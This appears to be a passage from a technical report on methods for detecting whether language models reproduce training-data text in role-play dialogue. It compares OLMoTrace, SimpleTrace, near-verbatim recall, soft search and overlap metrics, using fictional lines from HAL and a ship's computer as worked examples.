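The search begins by splitting the reply into Llama 2 tokens and finding the maximal matching spans. A span can't contain a full stop or line break except as its last token, and it can't begin or end in the middle of a word. According to the pseudocode in Liu's thesis, the software finds the longest match starting at each word, then shortens it until it obeys both rules.

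Most of these spans are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace next keeps only the least probable ones. It gives each span $s$ a score, the product of how common its tokens are in the training data, and keeps the $K$ spans with the lowest scores:

$$p(s) = \prod_{t \in s} p(t), \qquad K = \lceil 0.05\,L \rceil$$

Here $p(t)$ is token $t$'s share of all tokens in the training data, and $L$ is the length of the reply in tokens. For a 200-token reply, $K$ is 10, so if the search found 60 spans, OLMoTrace would discard 50 of them.

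Suppose two of the 60 spans are "before you do this" and "the harbour lights", and that each word is a single token. If each word in "before you do this" is one token in 200, the span scores $(1/200)^4$, or about $6 \times 10^{-10}$. If "the" is one token in 25, "harbour" one in 200,000 and "lights" one in 50,000, then "the harbour lights" scores $4 \times 10^{-12}$. Although shorter, it ranks ahead because it is less probable. Length still matters a great deal, since every extra token lowers the score. Ten tokens as common as those in "before you do this" would score about $10^{-23}$ and rank ahead of both.

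For each span it keeps, OLMoTrace retrieves up to 10 passages from the training data, chosen at random if the span occurs more than 10 times. An early version discarded these more frequent spans, which would have excluded most well-known film lines. Liu and colleagues dropped this rule because many documents have more than 10 copies in the pretraining data.

The fourth step tidies the display. OLMoTrace joins overlapping spans into one highlight and combines passages that come from the same document.

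Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by the words it shares with a query and gives rare words more weight. The query is the user's prompt together with the model's reply. Longer replies produce higher scores, so OLMoTrace divides each score by 0.18 times the number of characters in the reply. It labels a result of 0.7 or more as high relevance, 0.5 to 0.7 as medium and anything lower as low. With these thresholds, 14% of the documents in a test on 98 conversations counted as highly relevant.

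Liu and colleagues measured speed on the same 98 conversations, which came from Ai2's internal use of its models. The replies averaged 458 tokens, and the first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per reply on a machine with 64 processors and 40 terabytes of fast disk. Most of that time goes to reading the disk. Each token needs about 40 steps of binary search in each of 12 shards, with two disk reads per step, for a total of 960 reads. At 80,000 reads a second, a 100-token reply takes about 1.2 seconds. The wait is short enough for a chatbot user, but processing 10,000 replies of average length this way, one after another, would take more than 12 hours.

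Of the documents that OLMoTrace retrieved for these conversations, 96.7% were from pretraining, 0.9% from midtraining and 2.4% from post-training. Post-training data makes up only about 0.03% of the tokens, so its documents turned up about 70 times as often as expected from its size. More than half of the retrieved post-training documents came from the preference pairs. Liu notes that the shares depend heavily on the topic, so they could be quite different for role-play.

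### Copied dialogue in OLMoTrace

OLMoTrace is designed to help readers explore a reply, and most of its choices suit that purpose. Several of them make it harder to tell whether a character's lines are copies.

The rule about full stops and line breaks splits copied dialogue into pieces. If Orrin's plea came whole from a novel, OLMoTrace would report two spans, one ending at "Captain." and the other at "do this." The plea is about 25 tokens, so $K$ is 2 and the filter would keep both. Each span is much weaker evidence than a single 25-token match. A reader could still notice that both lead to the same document, unless the random choice of 10 passages left that document out.

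A random sample of matching documents could easily miss the script of a famous exchange. If a line occurs in 400 documents, of which 20 contain the script and the rest are quotation pages, a random choice of 10 would miss the script about 60% of the time.

The highlights also can't be used as an overlap rate. If a 200-token reply were copied entirely from a single script, with 25 sentences of 8 tokens each, the search would find 25 spans and the filter would keep 10. OLMoTrace would then highlight 80 tokens, or 40% of the reply.

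Even an entirely new reply could be heavily highlighted. The filter has no minimum score, so it keeps the 10 least probable spans of a 200-token reply even if all of them are stock phrases. In the 98 conversations, the spans it kept averaged 10.4 tokens, and ten spans of that length would cover about half of a 200-token reply if they didn't overlap. The number of highlights therefore mostly reflects the reply's length, so a researcher who wants an overlap rate needs the full set of spans from before the filter.

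The filter is more likely to drop spoken lines than most other writing, because characters tend to speak in short, common words. "I'll be back" is one of the best-known lines in film, but its common words would give it a fairly high score. In a long reply, the filter would probably drop it and keep a run of technical words about engines.

Joining overlapping spans can also produce a highlight that occurs nowhere in the corpus. For the reply "home we will go", the seven-word corpus contains the overlapping spans "home we will" and "we will go", so OLMoTrace would highlight all four words, even though the full phrase isn't in the corpus. In a role-played speech, two stock phrases could join up and look like one long copied sentence. A researcher should search for the full text of any long highlight before counting it as a copy.

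The ranking can also be misleading. Documents that share many words with the prompt and reply come first, which helps when the source is a similar scene. But a copy of the line in an unrelated document, such as a programming exercise that uses film quotations as sample text, would rank near the bottom even though it matches just as exactly.

### Which models OLMoTrace covers, and how much of its code is public

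OLMoTrace runs in the Ai2 Playground, a website where people can chat with Ai2's models. When OLMoTrace launched in April 2025, Ai2 listed three supported models: OLMo 2 32B Instruct, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. Ai2 added support for OLMo 3 later that year. The software developer Simon Willison tried the tool and quotes Ai2's announcement of this support, which uses the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3-Think as its example. In its December newsletter, Ai2 (2025) still described OLMoTrace as a Playground feature. The list of models may have changed since, so researchers who use the website should check which models it offers and record the model and date with each result.

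Running the tool elsewhere is harder because accounts differ on how much of its code is public. Its developers, Liu and colleagues, call OLMoTrace "fully open-source" in their abstract, but later in the paper they claim this only for the core of the system and link to a code repository named infinigram-api. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025), the launch announcement, gives the same repository as the code. Barmina and colleagues write that the OLMoTrace code is not public and that this repository contains only a wrapper, a thin layer of software that sends queries to infini-gram.

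The repository may contain more than a wrapper. On the Hugging Face page for the paper by Liu and colleagues, a reader posted the log of a failed attempt to build the software, and a component called "infini-gram-attribution-worker" appears in it. We can't tell from the name which of the five steps the component carries out. The pseudocode in Liu's thesis is detailed enough for a programmer to reimplement the span search.

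### SimpleTrace

Barmina and colleagues wrote their own publicly available tool, SimpleTrace, which follows the OLMoTrace procedure on infini-gram indexes but processes large batches of replies. SimpleTrace also changes several of the choices that cause problems with dialogue. Its text mode keeps the rules about sentences and words, while its mixed mode, which Barmina and colleagues used for all their experiments, drops them.

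| | OLMoTrace | SimpleTrace in mixed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Full stops and line breaks | End a span | Don't end a span |
| Minimum span length | No minimum | 4 tokens |
| Filter | Keeps the $\lceil 0.05L \rceil$ least probable spans | The same |
| Overlapping spans | Always joins them | Joins them only if the combined text is in the corpus |
| Choice of 10 passages | Random | Random, but the same on every run |
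| Whole reply | No separate lookup | Looks it up as one string |

With these changes, the 25 copied sentences would appear as one match of 200 tokens, and SimpleTrace would also show that the whole reply occurs in a training document. SimpleTrace retrieves up to $5L$ tokens around each match, so for this reply a researcher could read up to 1,000 tokens of the source and see whether the scene is similar.

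SimpleTrace keeps the filter, so it still returns only some of the matching spans. If a reply mixes many short copied lines with new text, the filter could remove some of the copied lines.

If the longest match starting at one token is 12 tokens long, the longest match starting at the next token must be at least 11 tokens long, because the same passage continues. SimpleTrace uses this to skip many full lookups, which makes the search faster without changing the results.

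Barmina and colleagues tested whether SimpleTrace finds text known to be in the corpus. They sampled 90 documents from three indexes (Common Pile, Dolma 3 and a Danish corpus) and made four queries from each. One query used the whole document, up to 1,000 tokens, and the other three used 128-token sections from its start, middle and end. SimpleTrace found the exact text of all 360 queries and retrieved the source document for 357. The text of the other three occurred in more than 10 documents, so the source wasn't among the 10 that SimpleTrace picked. This is good evidence that the tool rarely misses a long exact copy.

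They also compared SimpleTrace with their own rewrite of OLMoTrace. Both tools found the correct longest match in all 19,080 lookups, but their highlights differed. In 300 replies written by models, both tools highlighted 75% of the tokens that either one highlighted. SimpleTrace's spans can continue past the end of a sentence, which explains 88% of the tokens that only it highlighted. The highlights probably differ more for dialogue, where sentences are short.

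SimpleTrace traced 64 passages of training text in 7.4 seconds on the Dolma 3 index, while the rewritten OLMoTrace took 141 seconds. Ai2's own system may well be faster than the rewrite, so the 19-to-1 ratio is only a rough guide. SimpleTrace is still the more practical choice for a study with tens of thousands of replies.

All 360 validation queries were exact copies of training text. If a model changes one word in the middle of a 25-token line, the span search returns two matches of about 12 tokens each, only slightly longer than the average highlight in an ordinary OLMoTrace result.

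## Finding copies that have been slightly changed

Suppose a hospital computer in a novel in the training corpus pleads with the woman about to switch it off: "I have watched over your sleep for eleven years, Doctor. Let me see the harbour lights before you do this." Orrin's plea is the same except that it says "Captain" instead of "Doctor". A reader who saw the two side by side would call Orrin's version a copy, but an exact-match search returns two separate matches, the nine words before the changed word and the ten words after it.

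### How small changes break up a match

Each row below makes one change to the novel's 20-word line and counts the words in the exact matches that are left.

| Change | Text in the reply | Words in each match |
|---|---|---:|
| Name | "...eleven years, Captain. Let me..." | 9 and 10 |
| Tense | "I watched over your sleep..." | 1 and 18 |
| Punctuation | "...eleven years... Doctor. Let me..." | 9 and 11 |
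| Line break | A new line before "Let me" | 10 and 10 |

The tense change comes near the start of the line, so most of the line still matches. The other three changes split the line roughly in half, leaving pieces not much longer than chance matches.

These changes are likely in role-play, partly because the character usually addresses the user by name. In the film, HAL calls the astronaut Dave, but a model playing HAL for a user called Priya will probably say "Priya". If it does so in every sentence, no exact match with the script can be longer than the text between two uses of the name. Role-play replies also tend to interrupt speech with actions, often between asterisks, where a novel might have "she said" or nothing.

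Models sometimes make small changes to text they have memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) gives two examples in which the measured probability of the exact passage was zero, but versions within five edits of it had a total probability of 0.82 in one example and 0.86 in the other.

### Normalising the text

The mildest fix is to put both texts in a common form before comparing them. Replacing every line break with a space lets the search find the copy in the last row of the table, and removing punctuation lets it find the one in the third. This loses very little, because long passages that differ only in spacing and punctuation are still unlikely to match by chance.

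Any change made to a reply before searching, such as removing commas, must also be made to the corpus. An ordinary index holds the corpus as published, so removing commas only from the reply would destroy existing matches. SimpleTrace avoids this problem by using the longest and rarest exact pieces of a reply to fetch documents. It then checks whether any of them contains the whole reply, ignoring differences in spacing and character encoding.

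When a character from a known work has been renamed, the researcher can restore the original name, changing "Priya" back to "Dave", and search again. Deleting stage directions and searching only the speech also helps. Neither step undoes a change of tense, and the researcher can't restore Orrin's original name because nobody knows in advance which novel to look in.

### Near-verbatim recall

Near-verbatim recall allows for small differences that haven't been specified in advance. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Extracting books from production language models* to measure how much of a book a chatbot had reproduced. It compares a source text $B$ with a model's output $G$, both split into words at the spaces.

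The software finds the longest run of words that the two texts share, then repeats the search in the text to the left and right of it. This gives a series of matching blocks. Block $k$ starts at word $i_k$ of the source and word $j_k$ of the output, and is $m_k$ words long. The gaps between one block and the next are

$$\Delta_k^{B} = i_{k+1} - (i_k + m_k), \qquad \Delta_k^{G} = j_{k+1} - (j_k + m_k)$$

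The software joins two neighbouring blocks if both gaps are short and of similar length:

$$\max(\Delta_k^{B}, \Delta_k^{G}) \le \tau_{\text{gap}} \quad\text{and}\quad |\Delta_k^{B} - \Delta_k^{G}| \le \tau_{\text{align}}$$

A joined block counts only the matching words, not those in the gap. The software then discards blocks below a minimum length. It joins and discards a second time with looser limits on the gaps and a higher minimum length. The score is the number of words in the surviving blocks divided by the length of the source:

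$$\text{nv-recall}(B,G) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_k m_k$$

Suppose Orrin's reply has a new tense, a new name and a stage direction: "I watched over your sleep for eleven years, Captain. \*The lights dim.\* Let me see the harbour lights before you do this." The reply is 22 words long and shares three blocks with the novel.

| Block | Words | Gap before it in the novel | Gap before it in the reply |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
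| "I" | 1 | | |
| "watched over your sleep for eleven years," | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| "Let me see the harbour lights before you do this." | 10 | 1 | 4 |

Ahmed and colleagues set the minimum length at 20 words in the first round and 100 in the second, because they would rather miss some copied text than count coincidental matches. Under those limits, Orrin's line scores zero. They also divide by the length of the source, which makes sense for a whole book but not for one line from it.

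Barmina and colleagues adapted the measure to short outputs. They divide by the length of the output, and their limits grow with that length. For a 22-word reply, the first round joins blocks across gaps of one word and keeps blocks of at least three words. The second round allows gaps of two words and keeps blocks of at least eight. In both rounds, the gaps in the two texts may differ in length by at most one word.

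With these limits, the first two blocks join into one eight-word block. The stage direction leaves a four-word gap in the reply, so the third block stays separate, but both blocks pass the second round. The score is $18/22$, or 82%. If the researcher deletes the stage direction first, all three blocks join and the score rises to $18/19$, or 95%.

The adapted limits can still miss a copied line in a long reply. In a 200-word reply, a matching block must have at least 20 words in the first round and 70 in the second, so even a perfect copy of the novel's line would score zero if everything around it were new. Scoring each speech separately solves this, but the limits for short speeches are very low. In a ten-word speech, a four-word block is enough, so the stock phrase "before you do this" would give a score of 40%.

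The blocks must also come in the same order in both texts, so if Orrin mentioned the harbour lights before the eleven years, only one of the two sentences would count.

More basically, measuring near-verbatim recall requires a document to compare with the reply. For HAL, that can be the script, but for Orrin, an exact search first has to find the novel, using whatever part of the line the model left unchanged. If the model altered every third or fourth word, the unchanged pieces would occur in thousands of documents and probably wouldn't identify the right one.

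### Soft search with SoftMatcha 2

A soft search searches the whole corpus for phrases that resemble the query, so no part of the copy has to match exactly. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this on more than a trillion tokens and allows words to be replaced, added or left out. Its predecessor, *SoftMatcha* (2025), allowed only replacements and could not handle corpora of that size.

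The tool represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. Given the query "see the harbour lights", the tool first lists words close to "see", such as "watch", and looks them up in the corpus. It extends each of these with words close to "the", looks up the resulting phrases, and drops any that never occur. It then does the same for "harbour" and "lights".

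Without dropping phrases early, the number of lookups would grow by a factor of about 5.2 with each extra token, or 2.6 million over nine extra tokens. Yoneda and colleagues drop phrases early and use two further shortcuts, which cuts the growth to a factor of 2.3 per token, or about 1,800 over the same nine.

To score a phrase of the same length as the query, the tool compares the two word by word. Let $c_i$ be the similarity of the vectors at position $i$, which is 1 for identical words. The score is

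$$\text{sim} = 1 - \log_{\beta}\Big(1 + \sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10{,}000$$

The similarity score for two phrases is slightly below that of their worst-matching pair of words. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63 and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score about 0.62. Each added or missing word lowers the score further, but common words such as "the" lower it much less than informative ones.

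The formula can give a role-play line a low score when only a name has changed. If one word differs, the score equals the similarity of that one pair, however long the rest of the phrase is. If "Dave" and "Priya" had a similarity of 0.3, a twelve-word line that matched the script in every other word would also score 0.3, and Yoneda and colleagues discard anything below 0.45 as usually irrelevant. The tool can also treat the name as one word left out and another added, but the penalty could be large because names are informative words. Searching separately for the words on either side of the name is safer.

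Soft search is fast, but its index takes a lot of storage. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages with about 1.4 trillion tokens, half of the soft searches took less than 90 milliseconds and 95% took less than 280. The index takes up 21.6 terabytes, and building it took 54 hours on a machine with 128 processors. At the same size per token, an index of Dolma 3 would need more than 90 terabytes. Queries can be at most 12 tokens long, so a researcher would have to search for Orrin's line in overlapping pieces.

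Yoneda and colleagues checked the tool's errors on the related problem of finding test questions that had leaked into training data. They cut 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks into ten-token pieces and flagged a question if at least 80% of its pieces had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and soft matching added 36. They read those 36 and found that 18 were the same question with small changes, 11 were the same question with different numbers, and 7 were false alarms.

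About a fifth of the extra matches were therefore wrong, which is tolerable if someone reads every one. But the test didn't measure how many altered questions the soft search missed. The error rate for dialogue could also be much higher, because characters use common words and many films contain similar short exchanges.

Soft matching doesn't guarantee that two matching phrases mean the same thing. For the query "olympics gold medalist", the tool scored "olympics silver medalist" at 84.8%. "Olympic gold medallist", which means the same as the query, scored only 82.0%. Words for different things often appear in the same contexts, so their vectors are close. The tool also misses paraphrases that replace one word with several. Yoneda and colleagues give the example of "U.S." and "United States", and the tool would probably also fail to match "deactivate me" with "switch me off".

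### Retrieval by meaning

The loosest of these methods compares whole passages by meaning, regardless of wording or order. Davydov and colleagues used it to measure how novel SmolLM and SmolLM2's outputs are relative to the models' full pretraining corpora.

The corpora were split into 512-token chunks, with neighbouring chunks overlapping by 50 tokens. An embedding model turned each chunk into a single vector representing its content. For each model-written text, the software retrieved the 100 chunks with the closest vectors. ColBERTv2, a more precise model, then compared those chunks with pieces of the text that were 50 to 500 tokens long, and the software kept the highest similarity for each piece.

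These raw scores are hard to interpret. When Davydov and colleagues scored human writing that was certainly not in the corpora, it still came out as similar to them, and by an amount that varied with length and subject. They therefore divided each piece's score by the median score of human text from the same domain, cut to the same length $k$:

$$\text{calibrated score}^{(k)} = \frac{\text{raw similarity}}{\tilde{\mu}_H^{(k)}}$$

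A score of 1 means the text is as close to the corpus as new human writing is, and a higher score means it is closer.

The main experiment used 1,210 Reddit posts and academic papers from Dolma, which neither model was trained on. In the prompted condition, a model continued the first 1,000 tokens of each document. In the unprompted condition, base models received no text, and chat models received a neutral instruction such as "Generate a text".

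Prompted text from SmolLM scored about 1, and prompted text from SmolLM2 scored slightly higher. Both models' unprompted text was closer to the corpora, especially in short pieces, and generally became less similar as the pieces grew longer. The prompted result is more relevant to role-play, because a role-play prompt also supplies context. But a short description of a ship's computer constrains a model much less than 1,000 tokens of an essay, so role-play outputs could fall anywhere between the prompted and unprompted results.

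Davydov and colleagues compared only the successful answers from SmolLM2's base and chat versions on three sets of tasks (mathematics, factual questions and rewriting). The chat versions' answers were further from the pretraining corpus. Part of that gap may come from answers learned in post-training, because the index left out post-training data. The researchers give the example of a model replying that, as an AI, it has no family.

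One example shows that a high score is weak evidence of copying. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the SmolLM2 base model answered that it is not harmful, and this answer scored 4.88. Many web pages must contain that fact, and the model could easily have phrased it without copying. The chat model gave a longer answer about blockages, which scored 0.51.

The scores also depend on which human answers are used as the baseline. With a different set, two of the SmolLM2 chat models swapped places. Nonsense scores as new because nothing in the corpus resembles it, although removing incoherent texts from a sample of 50 per model didn't change the overall trends. Davydov and colleagues say their measure compares groups of texts and is not a tool for identifying memorised content.

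For Orrin, retrieval by meaning would probably return many scenes in which a machine asks to stay switched on. These might include the hospital scene, but also a hundred stories that share no sentence with the reply. Such results are still useful because they can show that the corpus contained the kind of scene that abstract imitation would need. The method also requires a lot of computing. Davydov and colleagues used about 8,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, nearly all of it to turn the corpora into vectors.

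### How looser matching changes the evidence

A match is good evidence of copying if copied lines match much more often than new lines do. Loosening the search increases both rates, but the rate for new lines can grow far faster.

Suppose 5% of a character's lines are altered copies and the rest are new. The rates in the first two rows below are invented, and the last two rows follow from them.

| | Strict search | Loose search |
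|---|---:|---:|
| Altered copies that match | 40% | 90% |
| New lines that match | 0.1% | 30% |
| Chance that a matching line is a copy | 95% | 14% |
| Chance that a line without a match is a copy | 3% | 0.7% |

The loose search finds more than twice as many copies, but most of its matches are new lines that only share a theme with text in the corpus. It is better at ruling out copying than at confirming it, because a line that resembles nothing in the corpus is unlikely to be a slightly changed copy.

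The real rates for dialogue are unknown, but a researcher can estimate how often new lines match by running the same loose search on the invented-character and no-persona replies. The invented-character replies can also contain recited text, so this estimate may be somewhat too high.

It makes sense to record the strictest method that finds each match, and to treat anything found only by a loose search as a possible match that still has to be read. Shared details matter more than the similarity score. Many fictional machines plead for their lives and mention their years of service, so a shared theme could explain those similarities. It is no longer a good explanation if the output and the retrieved scene both have a computer that counts eleven years of watching someone sleep and then asks to see the harbour lights.

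## Turning matches into an overlap rate

An exact-match search over a few hundred role-played replies can return thousands of spans, most of them unrelated to the character. A 20-token match with a software licence adds as much to any overlap rate as one with a film script. The researcher should therefore read a sample of the matching documents and sort the spans by the kind of text they come from before counting anything.

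### Sorting the matches

Six kinds of match should cover most of what role-play output produces.

| Kind of match | Where the span occurs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical line | The published script, book or game, spoken by the same character | The model may have recited the character's own words |
| Quotation elsewhere | Reviews, quotation pages, forum posts, filler text in code | The same, but the model may have learned the line without its scene |
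| Fan fiction | New stories or forum role-play about the character | The words may come from another writer's imitation |
| Stock phrase | Many documents on unrelated subjects | Very little |
| Boilerplate | Licences, notices, templates | Copying, but not of dialogue |
| Post-training example | Chatbot conversations and sample replies | The model may have learned the line while becoming an assistant |

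A span can fit several rows. The line in which HAL refuses to open the doors, for example, probably occurs in copies of the script, on quotation pages and in fan fiction. It makes sense to check for stock phrases first. A span is a stock phrase if most documents in a random sample of its matches have nothing to do with the character or the work, even if the script also contains it. For any other span, the researcher can record every row it fits and the number of sampled documents in each.

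The sample should come from all occurrences of the span, because someone who reads only the top of OLMoTrace's ranked list will think a stock phrase is more closely tied to the character than it is.

Sorting matches by hand is slow, but a model can make a first pass. Barmina and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort 100 matching replies for each model and type of prompt, and they checked its labels. They selected the replies that matched in full and then those with the longest partial matches, so their categories describe only the longest matches. Estimating how much of an overlap rate comes from stock phrases requires a random sample of spans.

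Some long matches are loops, in which a model keeps repeating one phrase. A reply that repeats "I'm sorry" thirty times will match any document with a similar loop. When Comma continued everyday sentences, 130 of its replies had a match of at least 50 tokens, and in 36 of those replies, every such match was a loop. Barmina and colleagues exclude loops from their count of long matches. A role-play study should do the same, especially with a character like HAL, who repeats himself as the astronaut disconnects him.

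### What the Tolkien match proves

Liu and colleagues traced the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" from OLMo's Tolkien-style story to hobbit fan fiction. The phrase is short (five words, or about seven tokens), and the match proves only that it is in the training data.

A match looks stronger than it is when the document shares the query's subject. If a phrase occurs on travel blogs, in children's books and in one hobbit story, the hobbit story will rank first because the query was a story about hobbits.

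Still, the retrieved document is some evidence of a link with Tolkien. OLMoTrace's random choice of ten passages would include at least one hobbit story about 10% of the time if such stories made up 1% of the places where this phrase occurs, and about 89% of the time if they made up 20%. But the evidence is weak, because Liu and colleagues chose this example for their paper, presumably because the match was interesting.

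A better test would be to read 100 random occurrences and count how many concern hobbits. The researcher could also request the same story about an invented people, without mentioning Tolkien, and compare how often the phrase appears in many replies to each prompt. If it appeared far more often in the Tolkien stories, that would show the model associates it with that setting. Even then, exact matching couldn't show which text the model learned it from.

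### How relevant the retrieved documents are

Liu and colleagues also measured how relevant OLMoTrace's top documents are to the reply. A human expert scored the first five documents for each of the 98 conversations from their speed test. A document scored 0 if it was on a different topic, 1 if its topic was broader, 2 if it was on the right topic but in a slightly different context, and 3 if it matched directly. GPT-4o then scored documents from the same early version of the tool, and its scores mostly agreed with the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73). The researchers used GPT-4o's scores to tune the tool's settings.

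| Version | Scored by | First document | Average of top five |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

GPT-4o was a stricter judge than the expert, so its score of 1.82 for the final version's first documents can't be compared directly with the expert's 1.90. By GPT-4o's scores, tuning improved the first document from 1.73 to 1.82. Some of that gain may not carry over to other conversations, because the researchers chose the settings that GPT-4o scored well.

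In the final version, 55.1% of the top five documents scored 2 or 3, so nearly half were off topic or only loosely related. The scores also measure relevance, not copying. A long exact match in an unrelated document would score 0, and a hobbit story that shares only a stock phrase with the reply could score 3. Researchers can use the scores to choose which documents to read first, but they shouldn't use them to decide whether a span counts as copied.

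### Four ways to count

The simplest way to summarise the sorted matches is the longest span, the number of tokens in a reply's longest match. Barmina and colleagues average this over all replies, counting a reply without any match as zero.

The second measure is the share of tokens that lie in matches of at least $n$ tokens. For a reply of $L$ tokens with matching spans $s$, each treated as a set of token positions,

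$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{1}{L}\,\Big|\bigcup_{s:\,|s| \ge n} s\,\Big|$$

Taking the union of the spans means that a token in two overlapping spans counts once. The calculation is the same as for the coverage of a published work, except that the denominator is the length of the reply.

The full-match ratio is the share of replies that appear in full in a training document. The fourth measure, which Barmina and colleagues call R50, is the share of replies with a match of at least 50 tokens.

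These measures can give very different results for dialogue. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) cites an example in which "To be or not to be, that is the question." is 12 tokens long. The table applies each measure to that line and to a polite reply, assuming the new text contains no match of ten tokens or more.

| Reply | Longest span | Tokens in spans of 10 or more | Full match | Span of 50 or more |
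|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Hamlet's line alone | 12 | 100% | Yes | No |
| Hamlet's line in a 120-token reply, the rest new | 12 | 10% | No | No |
| "Thank you!" | 3 | 0% | Yes | No |

A 50-token threshold misses Hamlet's line in both replies. It would also miss Orrin's whole plea, which is about 25 tokens, and Wayne Gretzky's saying "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which Cooper and colleagues count as 17. An R50 of zero is therefore almost no evidence against recitation for a character who speaks in single lines. R50 works better for monologues and long exchanges.

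The full-match ratio has the opposite problem, because short outputs can inflate it. When DFM Decoder continued everyday sentences, 0.57% of its outputs occurred whole in the Common Pile, compared with 0.37% when it continued training documents. Most of the full matches were short outputs such as "Thank you!", and the 0.57% fell to zero when Barmina and colleagues required a full match of at least 50 tokens. A role-play turn may be only "Yes, Captain", so without a minimum length the ratio will mostly measure how short the replies are.

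Thresholds in characters raise the same difficulty. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni et al., 2024) defines its overlap rate as the share of text inside 50-character strings found in a snapshot of the web. Fifty characters is only about ten words, so this threshold suits dialogue much better than one of 50 tokens. But "Let me see the harbour lights before you do this." is 49 characters long, so it would count only if a neighbouring character matched too.

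For short turns, it's better to report the share of tokens matched at several thresholds than at just one. The order of the matches also matters. If three replies in a row match consecutive speeches in the same script, chance is a poor explanation, even if each match is only 12 tokens long.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

Barmina and colleagues' filtered prompts still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with the corpora, which gives a first estimate of chance overlap. Their everyday English sentences averaged fewer than 12 tokens, so more than half of a typical sentence matched. A seven-token match such as "I'm going on an adventure" is about average for text that nobody copied.

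Long matches were rare in these sentences. Of the prompts chosen to resemble the training data, none had a 20-token match in the Common Pile, and 0.8% had one in Dolma 3. But a longer text has more places for a match to begin, so its longest chance match tends to be longer. The chance level for a 12-token sentence is therefore too low to use as a baseline for a 120-token reply.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measured chance overlap in longer human writing. They took Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile, the corpus for the Pythia models, was collected, and cut each to 1,000 tokens. About 2% of the ten-token runs in this human writing occurred in the Pile, compared with 7% in text generated by Pythia-12B. The longest match in the human writing was 66 tokens. Many ten-token matches are therefore some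 evidence of copying, but any single one could easily be chance.

They also estimated the length beyond which almost no matches should occur by chance. Suppose 90% of the tokens in a text each carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, roughly a choice among three or four equally likely options. A run of $n$ tokens then has at least about $2^{1.62n}$ equally likely versions. This number exceeds the Pile's 334 billion tokens when $n$ is between 23 and 24, which agrees with their conclusion that almost all runs of 23 or more tokens should be new. The same calculation for the 4.6 trillion tokens behind OLMo 2 gives a length of about 26, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible versions by about three.

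Merrill and colleagues say their assumption may be strong, and it is less likely to hold for dialogue. Most words in "Good evening, ladies and gentlemen, and welcome to the show" are easy to predict from the words before them, with far less than 1.8 bits of uncertainty each. A threshold of about 25 tokens is still a reasonable starting point for a corpus of this size, as long as someone reads the spans that pass it.

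### Choosing a clean baseline

A poor baseline can reverse the result. Merrill and colleagues also tried the Pile's own validation set, which was set aside from training, as a baseline. A quarter of its documents shared a 50-token run with the training set, because the Pile contains duplicates. Pythia's output looked more original than this human-written text at every run length, but less original than the newer posts and papers for runs longer than four tokens.

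In *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021), McCoy and colleagues used text from each model's test set as the baseline and found that runs of more than six words were more often new in the models' output than in the baseline. The later study's results differ, but it also used much larger models and a much larger corpus, so the choice of baseline may not fully explain the difference.

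For role-play, the invented-character replies are a more direct baseline than human writing because they come from the same model and concern the same scene. The no-persona replies need more care because they may be a different kind of writing, and Aerni and colleagues found that explanatory writing overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing. If the HAL reply is a plea and the no-persona reply explains how to switch off a computer, the no-persona reply could overlap more simply because it is an explanation. Asking for a short story without a named character would give a fairer comparison.

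Both conditions also need the same sampling settings. With standard sampling, 93% of the ten-token runs in Pythia-12B's output were new. At a temperature of 0.5, which makes the model favour probable tokens more strongly, only 71% were. A difference in temperature between HAL and Orrin could therefore produce a larger gap in overlap rate than any copied script would.

### Matches that come from predictability

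A model can reproduce text it has never seen if the next words are easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues measured how often this happens with the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the model's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. For each passage, they gave the model 50 tokens and checked whether its most probable continuation reproduced the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

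| Length reproduced | Training passages | Later passages | Later rate as a share of training rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

The figures for later passages are the false-positive rates that the test can guarantee. The 50-token figure comes from a single later passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data, so the true rate for unseen text is probably close to zero.

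Cooper and colleagues compared each continuation with one particular passage. A role-play study that searches a corpus accepts a match anywhere in trillions of tokens, so ten-token coincidences should be considerably more common. The 24% figure therefore shouldn't be used as the share of that study's ten-token matches that are coincidences.

They also ran a deliberately absurd test that shows why controls are necessary. When they asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat a passage from the prompt, it succeeded with 70.1% of training passages and 70.6% of later ones. Without the later passages for comparison, 70% would have looked like a very high rate of memorisation. A role-play prompt that quotes HAL's lines can also make copying from the prompt look like memorisation, on a smaller scale.

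### Rarity weighting

Measuring a span by its length gives every token equal weight, whereas OLMoTrace's span score also favours rare tokens. When Liu and colleagues ranked spans by this score instead of length, the share of first documents that GPT-4o judged relevant rose from 57.1% to 64.3%.

The same idea can give a weighted overlap rate. Each token $t$ gets the weight $-\log p(t)$, where $p(t)$ is its share of the training data, so rare words weigh more. The rate is the total weight of the matching tokens divided by the total weight of the reply:

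$$\text{weighted overlap}_n = \frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{spans of at least } n} -\log p(t)}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{reply}} -\log p(t)}$$

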